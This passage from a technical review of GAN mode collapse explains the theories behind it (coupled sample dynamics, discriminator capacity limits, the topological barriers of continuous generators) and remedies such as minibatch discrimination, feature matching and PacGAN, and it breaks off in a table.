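Recent theory has made more progress on the cycling than on the collapse. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty that, in the Dirac-GAN, pulls G's point towards a running average of its past positions. Without the penalty, the equations near equilibrium have a pair of purely imaginary eigenvalues, which correspond to the endless orbit. Any positive penalty gives all the eigenvalues negative real parts, so small deviations shrink to zero. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) uses a feedback controller to obtain a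 similar guarantee for general minimax problems. Both guarantees apply only near an equilibrium, and *Controlled-Minimax* notes that convergence from distant starting points is often neither guaranteed nor understood.

In *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, Bond and Doğan (2026) follow the whole path of training. They can do this because their networks are very simple. G is linear, and D's score is a quadratic function of its input. G has to learn the few directions in which high-dimensional data vary. As the number of dimensions grows, the random path of training approaches the solution of a fixed set of differential equations. An earlier model of this type had separate regimes of recovery, oscillation, failure and mode collapse.

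In the new model, G's latent codes can have different variances and correlations from the hidden factors behind the data. If G underestimates the factors' variances and correlations, full recovery can become unstable, and training can have other equilibria in which G's directions only partly match the data's. A generator can therefore settle at an incomplete solution without cycling. Bond and Doğan present these mechanisms as proven for their model and as hypotheses for deeper networks.

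### Why samples move together

An orbit reduces variety only if many samples move together. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early explanation of why they do in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016). D processes each input alone, so its score for one sample can't depend on how similar the others are. Nearby samples receive nearly parallel gradients, and nothing in those gradients pushes them apart. They all move towards the point that D currently scores highest. Once they coincide, D learns to reject that point, but identical samples receive identical gradients, so the whole group moves on together.

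In *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022) replaced G with 2,000 movable points in a plane and trained D on a ring of eight Gaussians. In the first run, each point followed only D's slope at its own position. The points split up and soon covered all eight clusters even though D scored each point separately, so separate scoring was not enough to cause collapse.

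In the second run, the points also influenced one another, as samples from a real generator do. All samples share G's weights, so a weight change that improves one sample moves the others too. For N points, the velocity of point $X_a$ was proportional to

$$\underbrace{\frac{g_1 - g_2}{N}\,\nabla D(X_a)}_{\text{slope at this point}} \;+\; \underbrace{g_2\,\langle \nabla D \rangle}_{\text{average slope over all points}}$$

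g₁ is the effect of D's slope at a point on that point itself, and g₂ is its effect on each of the other points. Durr and colleagues set g₂ to a fifth of g₁. With 2,000 points, the average slope then has 500 times the weight of a point's own slope. The cloud stayed in one piece and moved from cluster to cluster indefinitely, as in the ordinary GAN of Metz and colleagues.

The average slope can still be small if D's lowest score lies at the centre of the cloud, because the slopes on opposite sides cancel. Each point's own slope can then pull the cloud apart. If the lowest score lies off-centre, the entire cloud slides away before it can split. This explains why stronger coupling required more updates of D for each update of G to prevent collapse. With more updates, D could place its lowest score more precisely.

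The experiment refines Salimans and colleagues' explanation. Parallel gradients matter because shared weights add them up and apply the sum to every sample. But the model assumes an infinitely wide generator with fixed coupling, trained on the same latent codes throughout. In Goodfellow's experience, extra discriminator updates rarely bring a clear improvement, which suggests the result may not carry over directly to image GANs.

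*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) derives a similar coupling from a formula for G's expected output. D sets the direction of each correction, and the coupling spreads it across latent codes, so a preference for one mode can pass from a few codes to many. According to the paper, explaining what creates the preference requires further analysis.

### A single decision boundary

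In the accounts above, G's problems arise because D responds late or imprecisely. Sun and colleagues found an obstacle that remains even when D responds perfectly. They considered n fixed real points and n movable generated points, and computed the value of every arrangement under the best possible D, so the minimum and maximum are in the right order. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025), a set of lecture notes, also warns that collapse can happen with this order.

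With two real points there are four cases. Sun and colleagues scale their values to half those of V:

| Position of the two generated points | Value under the best D |
|---|---|
| Neither is on a real point | 0 |
| One is on a real point, the other is on neither | −0.35 |
| Both are on the same real point | −0.48 |
| One is on each real point | −0.69 |

G is trained to minimise the value. The third row is the earlier example, in which both samples are at A and D scores A at 1/3 and B at 1. To reach the fourth row, one sample has to move from A to B. But an unrestricted D can classify the sample as fake as soon as it leaves A. The value rises to −0.35 and stays there until the sample lands exactly on B. Every small step away from the collapsed state raises the value, so the state is a strict local minimum.

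The general theorem covers n distinct real points. A local minimum of this kind occurs whenever every generated point lies on a real point and at least two generated points coincide. There are nⁿ ways to assign the generated points to real ones, and n! of them use each real point once, which leaves nⁿ − n! bad minima. For n = 2 there are two. For n = 10 there are about 9.996 billion, out of 10 billion assignments. The theorem also holds for two other common GAN losses, hinge and least-squares.

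Sun and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the discriminator using a single boundary to separate all real samples from all fake ones. The generator can get its samples classified as real by moving them just across the nearest part of that boundary, and they may then stay near one real point.

This does not contradict the 2014 proof that training converges if D is always optimal, because the proof assumes that G's distribution changes directly. If probability could pass straight from A to B, the value would fall steadily, from −0.48 to −0.66 when a quarter of the samples had moved and to −0.69 when half had. Real training moves samples through the space between them, where there are no data.

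The theorem also seems to conflict with the experiment of Durr and colleagues, in which a more precise D prevented collapse. The likely reason is that their D was a smooth network with a useful slope between the clusters. The D in the theorem can change its score arbitrarily sharply, so there may be no slope to guide a sample from A to B.

Sun and colleagues looked for the trap in actual training, using 100 real points in two clusters, at 0 and 4, and four-layer networks with the non-saturating loss. At iteration 2,800, the generated points were near 0, and D's scores were about 1/3 at 0 and 1 at 4, as predicted for the collapsed state. Training eventually escaped this bad minimum, and wider networks escaped sooner. Sun and colleagues add that a good starting point, careful tuning or longer training can also hide the effect.

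A comparison by Huang and colleagues gives stronger support. Their GAN that covered only 693 of Stacked MNIST's 1,000 modes covered all of them when they switched to the relativistic loss and kept the same networks and gradient penalties. With this loss, D scores each generated image relative to a real one. Sun and colleagues had proved that the loss has no such traps, because from any arrangement some path leads to the correct one without raising the value. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) cites that result as a reason for using the loss. However, gradient descent may not find that path, and Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic loss doesn't always converge without a penalty.

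### Whether the choice of divergence is to blame

A popular explanation is that GANs drop modes because of the divergence they minimise. The 2022 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* argues that the reverse KL divergence can dominate the loss and leads the generator to produce a single mode. Others blame the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Missing modes raise the reverse KL divergence far less than the forward KL. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains that unrealistic samples raise the reverse KL far more than the forward KL, and that the Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two errors symmetrically.

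Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) proved in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* that, with an optimal discriminator, the ordinary non-saturating loss minimises the softened reverse KL rather than the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They use this term for the KL divergence from an equal mixture of real and generated data to the real data alone.

Two simple generators illustrate the differences. The first covers half of the data in the right proportions and never produces the other half. The second covers all the data but places half of its samples where there are no data. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon and softened divergences multiplied by 4, so that all four divergences agree when the generator is nearly perfect.

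| Divergence | Half the data missing | Half the samples unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon (× 4) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite |
| Softened reverse KL (× 4) | 0.52 | infinite |

The loss that most GANs use thus penalizes a generator least for failing to cover parts of the data. Shannon and colleagues argue that this helps explain why such GANs produce good samples with poor diversity.

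Some small experiments also support the view that the choice of divergence affects mode coverage. *Cumulant GAN* (2020) changed only the divergence in a GAN with two small networks. The forward KL tended to cover all the modes, while the reverse KL tended to select a subset of them and had not covered them all after 10,000 iterations. *A Unified f-divergence Framework Generalizing VAE and GAN* (2022) tested a hybrid of a GAN and a variational autoencoder on MNIST. The hybrid produced only two distinct digits with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and all ten with the KL divergence. It also trains a density estimator, so its behaviour may differ from that of an ordinary GAN. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025), which covers another type of fast image generator, classifies divergences by how strongly they penalize missing modes.

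Goodfellow once believed that the Jensen–Shannon divergence explained why GAN samples are sharp, but by 2016 he had two arguments against blaming it for mode collapse. The first is that GANs trained to minimize the forward KL divergence still produced sharp samples from only a few modes. If the choice of divergence were the cause, these GANs should have covered nearly all the modes.

The work of Shannon and colleagues weakens this argument. Researchers had also proposed a non-saturating update for GANs that target other divergences. When applied to the forward KL, that update minimises the reverse KL, so a GAN trained this way would not test the forward KL, even if its name suggested that it did. The first argument therefore depends on how the GANs behind it were trained.

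Goodfellow's second argument, that the reverse KL doesn't favour few modes in general, is stronger. If the model is a single bell curve and the data form two separate humps, minimising the reverse KL fits the curve to one hump, because covering both would also mean covering the gap. A more flexible model would achieve a lower reverse KL by covering both humps. GANs often produce fewer modes than their networks could represent, and the reverse KL doesn't explain why. The same reasoning applies to the softened version, which is also zero only when the two distributions are identical.

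The wide range of Stacked MNIST scores for GANs with the ordinary loss also suggests that limited capacity doesn't fully account for collapse. It may explain why the smallest networks failed, but not why a standard DCGAN with millions of weights covered only about a tenth of the modes.

Arjovsky and Bottou show that if the real and generated images lie on thin surfaces that don't line up, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, however close the surfaces are. A collapsed generator and a varied one would then have the same divergence from the data. When they froze a DCGAN after 25 epochs and trained a new D from scratch, the new D's error quickly fell to almost zero, as this analysis predicts. G must therefore be learning from an imperfect D, whose gradients need not match those of the divergence that the theory assigns to the loss.

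The divergence probably affects how strongly training resists the loss of a mode, but it doesn't explain why a generator with enough capacity fails to cover the data. The coupled motion of samples and the barriers between modes explain that better, though neither implies that the adversarial game is the only cause. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) reports mode collapse in continuous normalising flows, which gradually transform simple noise into data and have no discriminator. The collapsed models had settled into stable solutions with low-rank weights, which act strongly in only a few directions. From the same intermediate weights, a small change in one direction led to a collapsed model, while a change in another direction led to one that covered the modes.

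## What discriminators cannot detect and generators cannot represent

Better training would not remove every cause of mode collapse. The 2014 proof that G reproduces the data distribution at equilibrium assumes that D can compute any function and that G can produce any distribution, but real networks can do neither. A discriminator of limited size may be unable to distinguish low-variety output from the data. A generator whose output changes continuously with the latent code cannot produce cleanly separated modes.

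### Neural-net distance

A loss computed from D's scores reflects only the differences that D is able to detect. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, turned this observation into a measure of the distance between two distributions μ and ν:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\Big|\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\,\Big|$$

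Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of discriminators that have a given design, p adjustable weights and scores between 0 and 1. The neural-net distance is the largest gap any of them can produce between the average scores of real and generated pictures. Suppose again that lizards make up 5% of the real pictures and 0.1% of the generated ones. If some network in $\mathcal F$ outputs 1 for lizards and 0 for everything else, the distance is at least 0.049. If no network in $\mathcal F$ can recognise lizards, the distance may be close to zero.

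If $\mathcal F$ instead contains every function with a slope of at most 1, the formula gives the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Wasserstein GANs are designed to minimise this distance, but their discriminators are also networks of limited size, so in practice they minimise a neural-net distance.

### The bounded-capacity theorem

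Take m random points from the data distribution and build a generator that returns only those points, all equally often. Arora and colleagues proved that, with high probability, its neural-net distance from the full distribution is at most ε if

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where c is a constant and L limits how quickly D's scores change as its weights change. Apart from the logarithm, about p/ε² images are enough to match the whole distribution for every discriminator with p weights. The result also covers the usual logarithmic loss, if a small adjustment keeps the logarithms finite.

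The proof works by covering the infinite set of discriminators with a finite one:

1. For any single discriminator, the average score on m random points is probably close to the average over the full distribution. The probability of an error above ε/4 shrinks exponentially as ε²m grows.
2. A small change in D's weights barely changes its scores, so a finite grid of discriminators comes close to all of them. The logarithm of the grid's size is proportional to p log(Lp/ε).
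3. The probabilities of error, added up over the whole grid, are still tiny once ε²m exceeds a multiple of p log(Lp/ε). This gives the formula for m.
4. Every other discriminator has a neighbour on the grid with nearly the same scores, so its error is at most ε/2.

Giving the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of weights. The m points can also be new, so a generator of this kind need not have memorised any training images.

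For real networks, p/ε² is large. The DCGAN discriminator that Lin, Khetan and colleagues trained had 4.3 million weights, so with ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 430 million points, before including the constant and the logarithm. Arora and Zhang estimated that a DCGAN trained on faces produced only about 160,000 distinct images. The theorem doesn't explain such a low number, since a discriminator of the same size might well have been able to detect the repetition.

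A random sample also keeps common modes in roughly the right proportions. If 5% of all animal pictures show lizards, about 5% of a random sample of 430 million will too. The theorem therefore mainly concerns repetition and the loss of rare modes. It implies widespread mode dropping only if the data have more modes than the sample has points, which is possible because the number of modes can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

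Making D much more powerful creates the opposite problem. Arora and colleagues considered two samples drawn separately from the same high-dimensional normal distribution, scaled so that a typical point has length 1. Two random points are then about 1.4 apart, and few points in one sample are close to any point in the other unless the samples are exponentially large. The samples' Wasserstein distance exceeds 1 and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, the maximum, even though they come from the same distribution. A loss based on either measure would therefore penalise a perfect generator. *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste* (2026) still describes this as a trade-off in which a set of discriminators that is too large generalises poorly and one that is too small fails to discriminate.

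### Discriminator size and measured variety

Solutions with little variety can even be approximate equilibria. Arora and colleagues constructed some in which D outputs 1/2 everywhere and G combines roughly p/ε² smaller generators, each of which may produce little more than a single image. But they point out that training won't necessarily find these equilibria. It might avoid them for reasons nobody yet understands.

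Arora and Zhang looked for signs of the effect by training DCGANs on faces with discriminators of eight different widths, keeping all other settings the same. The widest discriminator had eight times as many channels per layer as the narrowest, and so about 64 times as many weights. They estimated each generator's support with the birthday paradox test. The estimate grew almost in proportion to the number of discriminator weights and then levelled off. They suggest that beyond this point extra width may add little useful capacity unless other features, such as depth, also change.

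The near-linear growth matches the theorem's dependence on p. But Arora and Zhang call the experiment a crude first test, and it can't separate what D can detect from how well D guides G, because a wider discriminator also changes the gradients that G receives throughout training. On Stacked MNIST, the ordinary GAN of Metz and colleagues covered only 628 of the 1,000 modes with a discriminator of about 2,000 weights. At ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 200,000 for this discriminator. A random sample of that size would contain all 1,000 modes, so something other than the theorem must account for the missing ones.

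### Discriminators matched to a family of generators

The generator in the bounded-capacity theorem returns a finite list of points, which many kinds of network can't do. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2019) therefore requires D to be powerful only against the distributions that G's architecture can produce. Under this property, called restricted approximability, a small neural-net distance must imply a small Wasserstein distance for every generator in the family. If the modes are far apart compared with that Wasserstein distance, G must cover most of them.

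Their main example is an invertible generator, a network that also works in reverse, from a sample back to its latent code. The reverse calculation gives the density of any sample. A discriminator slightly deeper than G can therefore compute the logarithm of the density ratio exactly, which is the logit of an ideal discriminator. The gap between its averages on real and generated data is

$$\mathbb E_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\Big[\log\tfrac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{model}}}\Big]-\mathbb E_{p_{\text{model}}}\!\Big[\log\tfrac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{model}}}\Big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_{\text{model}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{model}}\|p_{\text{data}})$$

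If G nearly drops a mode, the first term on the right becomes large, so D detects this. The number of training examples required grows only polynomially with the dimension. Bai and colleagues proved similar guarantees for normal distributions, where discriminators with a single artificial neuron suffice, and for certain generators whose latent codes have fewer dimensions than their samples.

The guarantee requires that some generator in the family reproduce the data exactly, that D come from the matching family, and that training reach a low loss against the best such D. The paper leaves open how to achieve that low loss. Bai and colleagues think invertible networks probably can't generate real image data, so only the version with smaller latent codes is likely to be relevant to photographs.

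In experiments on a circle and a spiral, Bai, Ma and Risteski found that ordinary discriminators with two hidden layers of 50 units were good enough for the neural-net distance to correlate strongly with the Wasserstein distance during training. They conjecture that lack of diversity in practice comes from poor optimisation. Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment supports this, since a newly trained discriminator could easily separate a DCGAN's samples from real images.

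No such guarantee can cover all generators if a standard cryptographic assumption is correct. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. These functions stretch a short string of random bits into a longer one that no polynomial-size circuit can distinguish from true randomness, and each output bit depends on only a few input bits. A function that stretches 100 bits to 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so it misses almost all of them.

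Chen and colleagues converted such functions into shallow neural networks that take normally distributed latent codes as input. No discriminator of polynomial size and steepness can distinguish the networks' output from the target distribution, although the Wasserstein distance between the two stays large. Even unlimited data and perfect optimisation would not rule out these generators. But the proof constructs their weights directly and doesn't show that gradient descent would find them.

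### Why a continuous generator can't separate modes

The generator G is continuous, so it maps connected sets to connected sets. The latent codes come from a normal distribution, whose support is connected. If the data lie in two separate pieces, a generator that never produces samples outside them can therefore produce samples from only one, as *Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) proves.

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) gives a minimal example. The real data take the values −2 and +2 equally often, and the latent code z is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. An ideal generator would jump from −2 to +2 at z = 0, but a continuous one has to pass through every value in between. If its slope is at most L, the crossing takes up a stretch of z at least 4/L long. The full range of z has length 2, so at least 2/L of the samples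 fall between the modes, or 10% when L = 20. A continuous generator can avoid this only by producing just one of the two values.

With normally distributed codes, the position of the crossing matters. Suppose that the data form two equal clusters, A and B, separated by a gap s, and that G can stretch distances by at most a factor L. Let the first number in z decide the outcome, with low values giving A and high values giving B. The codes in between form a strip at least s/L wide. If s = 10 and L = 10, the strip has width 1:

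| Strip of codes | Samples in A | Samples in between | Samples in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 to 0.50 | 30.9% | 38.3% | 30.9% |
| 0.28 to 1.28 | 61.1% | 28.9% | 10.0% |
| 1.33 to 2.33 | 90.8% | 8.2% | 1.0% |

Moving the strip towards the tail of the normal distribution reduces the number of bad samples, but nearly eliminates cluster B. A steeper generator could keep both clusters with fewer bad samples. With L = 100, a central strip would contain only 4% of the samples.

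No other arrangement of the codes does better, because a straight cut gives the smallest boundary between two parts of a normal distribution. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) used this result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It also proved, under some symmetry assumptions, that if L stays fixed and G covers a fixed share of the modes, precision falls towards zero as the number of modes grows. In the paper's two-dimensional experiments with Wasserstein GANs, precision was close to zero for 25 clusters spaced 27 units apart. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) describes the strips as walls in latent space and derives a similar bound.

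The training loss determines whether G does better by dropping B or by keeping the strip. With an optimal discriminator, the ordinary non-saturating loss gives an infinite penalty for samples outside the data's support but only a finite one for missing modes, so it favours dropping B. The Wasserstein distance favours keeping the strip, because it is 0.5s if G drops B but only about 0.1s if G keeps a central strip with 38% of the samples. Goodfellow's argument that the reverse KL divergence doesn't favour covering fewer modes assumed a model flexible enough to cover them all, and a limit on G's steepness removes that flexibility.

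### Evidence from trained generators

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues showed in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) that limiting steepness can directly cause mode dropping. Their data came from two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −10 and +10. When they used spectral normalisation to keep G's slope below 1, its samples concentrated on one curve. With a slope of 1, G can reproduce the curve at +10 exactly by adding 10 to the code. With target slopes of 5, 15 and 25, G began to produce both curves, but training also became more prone to mode collapse.

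They also proved how steep an exact solution must be. For two equal bell curves with standard deviation σ and centres s apart,

$$L \;\ge\; \sigma\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ = 1, the minimum is about 3,000 for s = 8 and about 5 × 10²¹ for s = 20. The supports are connected because bell curves never reach zero, so an exact solution exists, but it may be far too steep to learn.

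With images, the more visible effect is samples that fall between modes. Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on 20,000 faces and 20,000 bedrooms. It produced both classes in almost the right proportions, but also images that blended a face and a bedroom. On MNIST, Tanielian and colleagues found that the samples where G was steepest included shapes halfway between a 0 and a 6. Discarding the 20% of samples where G was steepest raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% and lowered recall from 93.7% to 91.8%. These results confirm the geometric argument, but neither generator had dropped a whole class.

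The argument rules out an exact match but allows a close one. According to *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a large enough family of generators can come arbitrarily close to any finite dataset in Wasserstein distance. In *Explicit Density Approximation for Neural Implicit Samplers Using a Bernstein-Based Convex Divergence* (2025), a small continuous generator trained with a different loss cleanly separated two crescent-shaped clusters and matched the data better than the same network trained as a GAN. Limited capacity also can't explain why Huang and colleagues' GAN missed modes on Stacked MNIST, since the same networks covered all of them when trained with the relativistic loss.

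No one knows whether photographs have separated modes. Khayatkhoei and colleagues assumed that they do. Salmona and colleagues suggest that the success of GANs on faces may mean that face images form a single mode, or at least have no widely separated modes.

### Generating in one step or many

A diffusion model applies its network many times, so moderate steepness at each step can build up to a very steep overall function. Salmona and colleagues found that such a model produced both bell curves with a much less steep network than the GAN's, but got the proportions of the two modes wrong on noisy copies of two images of digits. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, on grids of 9 to 900 clusters, an ordinary diffusion model's fit worsened as the number of clusters grew.

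The topological obstacle also applies to multi-step generation. *Morphological Flow Matching* shows that any smooth flow from noise to data faces it, with the steepness appearing near the end of the process. Generating in one step puts all of the steepness into a single function. *One-Step Generative Flows from Unpaired Data* (2026) proves a related impossibility result for flows that move samples along straight lines. Current one-step generators distilled from diffusion models therefore face the same geometric limit as GANs.

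Supplying a discrete label along with the noise avoids the problem, because G can then use a separate continuous function for each label. In the experiment with up to 900 clusters, diffusion models that received the cluster's number fitted the data well even with all 900. Labels help less when a class has several modes. Tanielian and colleagues found many malformed images among the samples of a class-conditional GAN where G's output changed fastest with the noise, especially for varied classes such as bubbles.

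## Remedies that make lack of variety costly to the generator

An ordinary discriminator scores each sample separately, so G can repeat a high-scoring image without penalty until D's weights change. Several remedies for mode collapse try to penalize repetition immediately. They have D compare samples with one another, account for D's likely response in G's loss, or require that the latent code be recoverable from G's output. Each addresses a fault in ordinary training, but none can overcome the limits of a continuous generator.

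### Minibatch discrimination

Salimans and colleagues, who blamed collapse on separate scoring, added a layer to D that measures how close each sample is to the rest of its batch. The layer works as follows:

1. An intermediate layer of D turns each sample $x_i$ into a list of A features, $f(x_i)$.
2. The new layer multiplies these features by T, a learned array of A × B × C weights. The result is a matrix $M_i$ with B rows of C numbers.
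3. For each row b, the layer computes the L1 distance between $x_i$ and every sample $x_j$ in the batch, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their two rows.
4. A negative exponential converts each distance into a closeness between 0 and 1:

$$c_b(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\big(-\lVert M_{i,b} - M_{j,b} \rVert_1\big)$$

5. The layer adds up the closenesses over the batch, $o(x_i)_b = \sum_j c_b(x_i, x_j)$, and passes the B sums to the next layer of D together with $f(x_i)$.

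Real and generated samples go through this layer in separate batches. D still returns one score per sample, but it can now use the rest of the batch as side information.

For each sample in a batch of 64, D sums the sample's closeness to all 64 samples, counting its closeness to itself as 1. If all 64 are identical, every sum is 64. If every two samples are a distance of 3 apart, the closeness of each pair is e⁻³, or about 0.05, and the sums are about 4. A batch of eight different images, also 3 apart and each repeated eight times, gives sums of about 11. If real batches give sums near 4, D can classify the other two batches as fake even when every image in them is flawless.

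The sums change smoothly with the samples, so D's slope can now push similar samples apart. The push is strongest between nearly identical samples because the exponential is steepest at small distances. But if G's samples were more spread out than real ones, their sums would fall below 4, and D could learn to reject those too.

Salimans and colleagues suggested that any discriminator that considers several examples together might help prevent collapse, and they used this idea to explain the success of batch normalisation in DCGAN's discriminator. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over the current batch, so each sample's score depends on the other samples in the batch.

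### The CIFAR-10 ablation

To find out which of their techniques mattered, Salimans and colleagues trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 with most of them and then removed them one at a time. They compared the versions by Inception score:

| Version | Inception score |
|---|---|
| Real images | 11.24 |
| Full set of techniques | 8.09 |
| Ordinary instead of virtual batch normalisation | 7.54 |
| No class labels, but with historical averaging | 6.86 |
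| No label smoothing | 6.83 |
| No class labels | 4.36 |
| No minibatch features | 3.87 |

Real images can score above 10 because the classifier sorts them into ImageNet's classes rather than CIFAR-10's ten. The full set did not include feature matching or historical averaging.

In the ablation by Salimans and colleagues, removing the minibatch features lowered the Inception score the most, from 8.09 to 3.87. This drop was larger than the one from removing the class labels, and historical averaging couldn't make up for it. They also noted that every model that collapsed even partially had a relatively low score. But the Inception score reflects both quality and variety, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the drop came from lost variety.

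Virtual batch normalisation had a much smaller effect. With ordinary batch normalisation in G, the image from one latent code depends on the other codes in the batch. The virtual version normalises each example with statistics from that example and a reference batch, chosen once at the start of training. Processing two batches at each step takes more computation, so Salimans and colleagues used the technique only in G. It makes each output less dependent on the other codes in its batch but doesn't penalise similar outputs.

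The ablation tested the minibatch layer only as part of a larger set of changes. Lin, Khetan and colleagues later added the layer to ordinary GANs, with mixed results. On 25 clusters of points arranged in a grid, it raised the average number of clusters covered from 17.3 to 23.8. On eight clusters in a ring, with the same architecture, it lowered the average from 6.3 to 4.3. On Stacked MNIST, a DCGAN with the layer covered 24.5 modes, compared with 78.9 without it, and training was very unstable. The researchers suspected the layer had too many weights, because it increased the discriminator's weights from 4.3 million to 48 million.

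### Feature matching and historical averaging

Feature matching leaves D's training unchanged but gives G a different goal. G no longer tries to raise D's score. It tries to match the average features of real data, taken from an intermediate layer of D:

$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x}\, f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z}\, f(G(z)) \big\rVert^2$$

Training the discriminator selects the features that best separate real data from generated samples. Salimans and colleagues intended the new objective to stop the generator from overtraining on the current discriminator.

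In the example with two equally common modes, A and B, G produced only A, and with D fixed, the ordinary loss kept falling until every sample had moved to B. Suppose instead that D has one feature that equals 1 for A and 0 otherwise, and another that does the same for B. The real averages are (0.5, 0.5). If a share q of G's samples are in B, G's averages are (1 − q, q) and its loss is 2(q − 0.5)². This is lowest at q = 0.5, so G's best response to this fixed discriminator is to cover both modes equally.

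Whether feature matching penalizes collapse depends on the features, however. If D had a single feature, equal to −1 for A and +1 for B, the real average would be 0. A generator that always produced one image with a feature value of 0 would match it perfectly. D would then have to learn another feature to expose the collapse. Feature matching has a fixed point at which G reproduces the data exactly, but Salimans and colleagues could not guarantee that training reaches it.

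Feature matching was more useful for training classifiers than for making images. In semi-supervised learning, a classifier trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Salimans and colleagues used D as the classifier, training it to sort inputs into the real classes plus one class for generated samples. With 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers, it misclassified 8.1% of the test images, compared with 16.6% for the best earlier method they listed.

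Feature matching worked very well for training a classifier, while minibatch discrimination did not work at all. However, minibatch discrimination produced more convincing images. People could easily tell the feature-matching generator's digits from MNIST digits, but when the generator was trained with minibatch discrimination, paid annotators were right in only 52.4% of 2,000 votes, barely above chance. Salimans and colleagues said they did not yet fully understand how the generator and the classifier interact, but the results show that a generator can help train a classifier without producing convincing images.

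Historical averaging addresses cycling. It adds a penalty to each network's loss for moving away from the average of its past weights:

$$\Big\lVert \theta - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \theta[i] \Big\rVert^2$$

where θ[i] stands for the weights at step i. In the game V = xy, the two players circle the equilibrium, and their average position over a full circuit is the equilibrium itself. Pulling them towards the average therefore pulls them inwards. Salimans and colleagues found that the penalty led to equilibria in small games where gradient descent went into extended orbits.

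In the ablation, historical averaging raised the score of the GAN without class labels from 4.36 to 6.86. But it penalizes only changes in the weights, so a collapsed generator whose weights stopped changing would incur no penalty. Metz and colleagues found that unrolling performed better than historical averaging on the ring of eight clusters.

### Minibatch standard deviation

*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) replaced the minibatch layer with a simpler one. The new layer computes the standard deviation of each feature at each position over the batch, averages these values into one number, and gives it to D as an extra, constant feature map. The layer has no learned weights and no settings to tune, and it worked best near the end of D. Richer sets of statistics did not increase variation further.

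Karras and colleagues compared the two layers by measuring the distance between small patches of real and generated images at four levels of detail. Compared with using neither layer, minibatch discrimination worsened the results by raising the average distance from 8.07 to 9.84 on faces and from 6.54 to 8.43 on bedrooms. The simpler standard deviation layer lowered it to 7.04 on faces and made almost no difference on bedrooms, at 6.48. The gain on faces came from coarser structure, where the distance fell from 11.84 to 5.71, but at the finest level it rose from 9.20 to 13.94. Karras and colleagues used deliberately small networks and stopped training before it converged.

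On Stacked MNIST, the layer raised the number of modes covered by a small version of Huang and colleagues' GAN from 857 to 881, recovering only 24 of the 143 missing modes. They note that the reverse KL divergence barely improved.

The single number computed by a minibatch standard deviation layer measures how far samples spread, but not how they are arranged. Suppose the real data form four equal clusters at the corners (±1, ±1) of a square, and G produces only the opposite corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in both the real data and G's output, although G misses half the modes. D could detect the difference by learning another feature, such as the product of the two coordinates, which varies in the real data but not in G's output, but the layer doesn't ensure that D learns such a feature.

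### Packing several samples together

PacGAN, the method of Lin, Khetan and colleagues, gives D a pack of m independent samples, either all real or all generated, and D classifies the pack as a whole. Images are stacked like extra colour channels, so a pack of five greyscale digits of 28 by 28 pixels becomes one input of 28 by 28 by 5. D's first layer needs more weights for the larger input, but the rest of D, the generator and the loss stay the same.

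Packing increases the penalty for lost modes faster than the penalty for milder errors. In the earlier comparison of two generators, the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Generator A never produces values below 0.2, while generator B covers the whole range but produces too few values below 0.5. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data. If the loss counts only whether each classification is right or wrong, a discriminator that sees one sample at a time can therefore do no better against A than against B.

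With pairs, the two generators are no longer equally good. A can't produce a pair that contains a value below 0.2. The probability that a real pair contains at least one such value is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is now A's distance from the data. For B, only the half in which each value falls matters. A quarter of real pairs have both values in the upper half, but 0.7² = 49% of B's pairs do, so its distance is 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. The gap widens as the packs get larger:

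| Samples per pack | Distance for A | Distance for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
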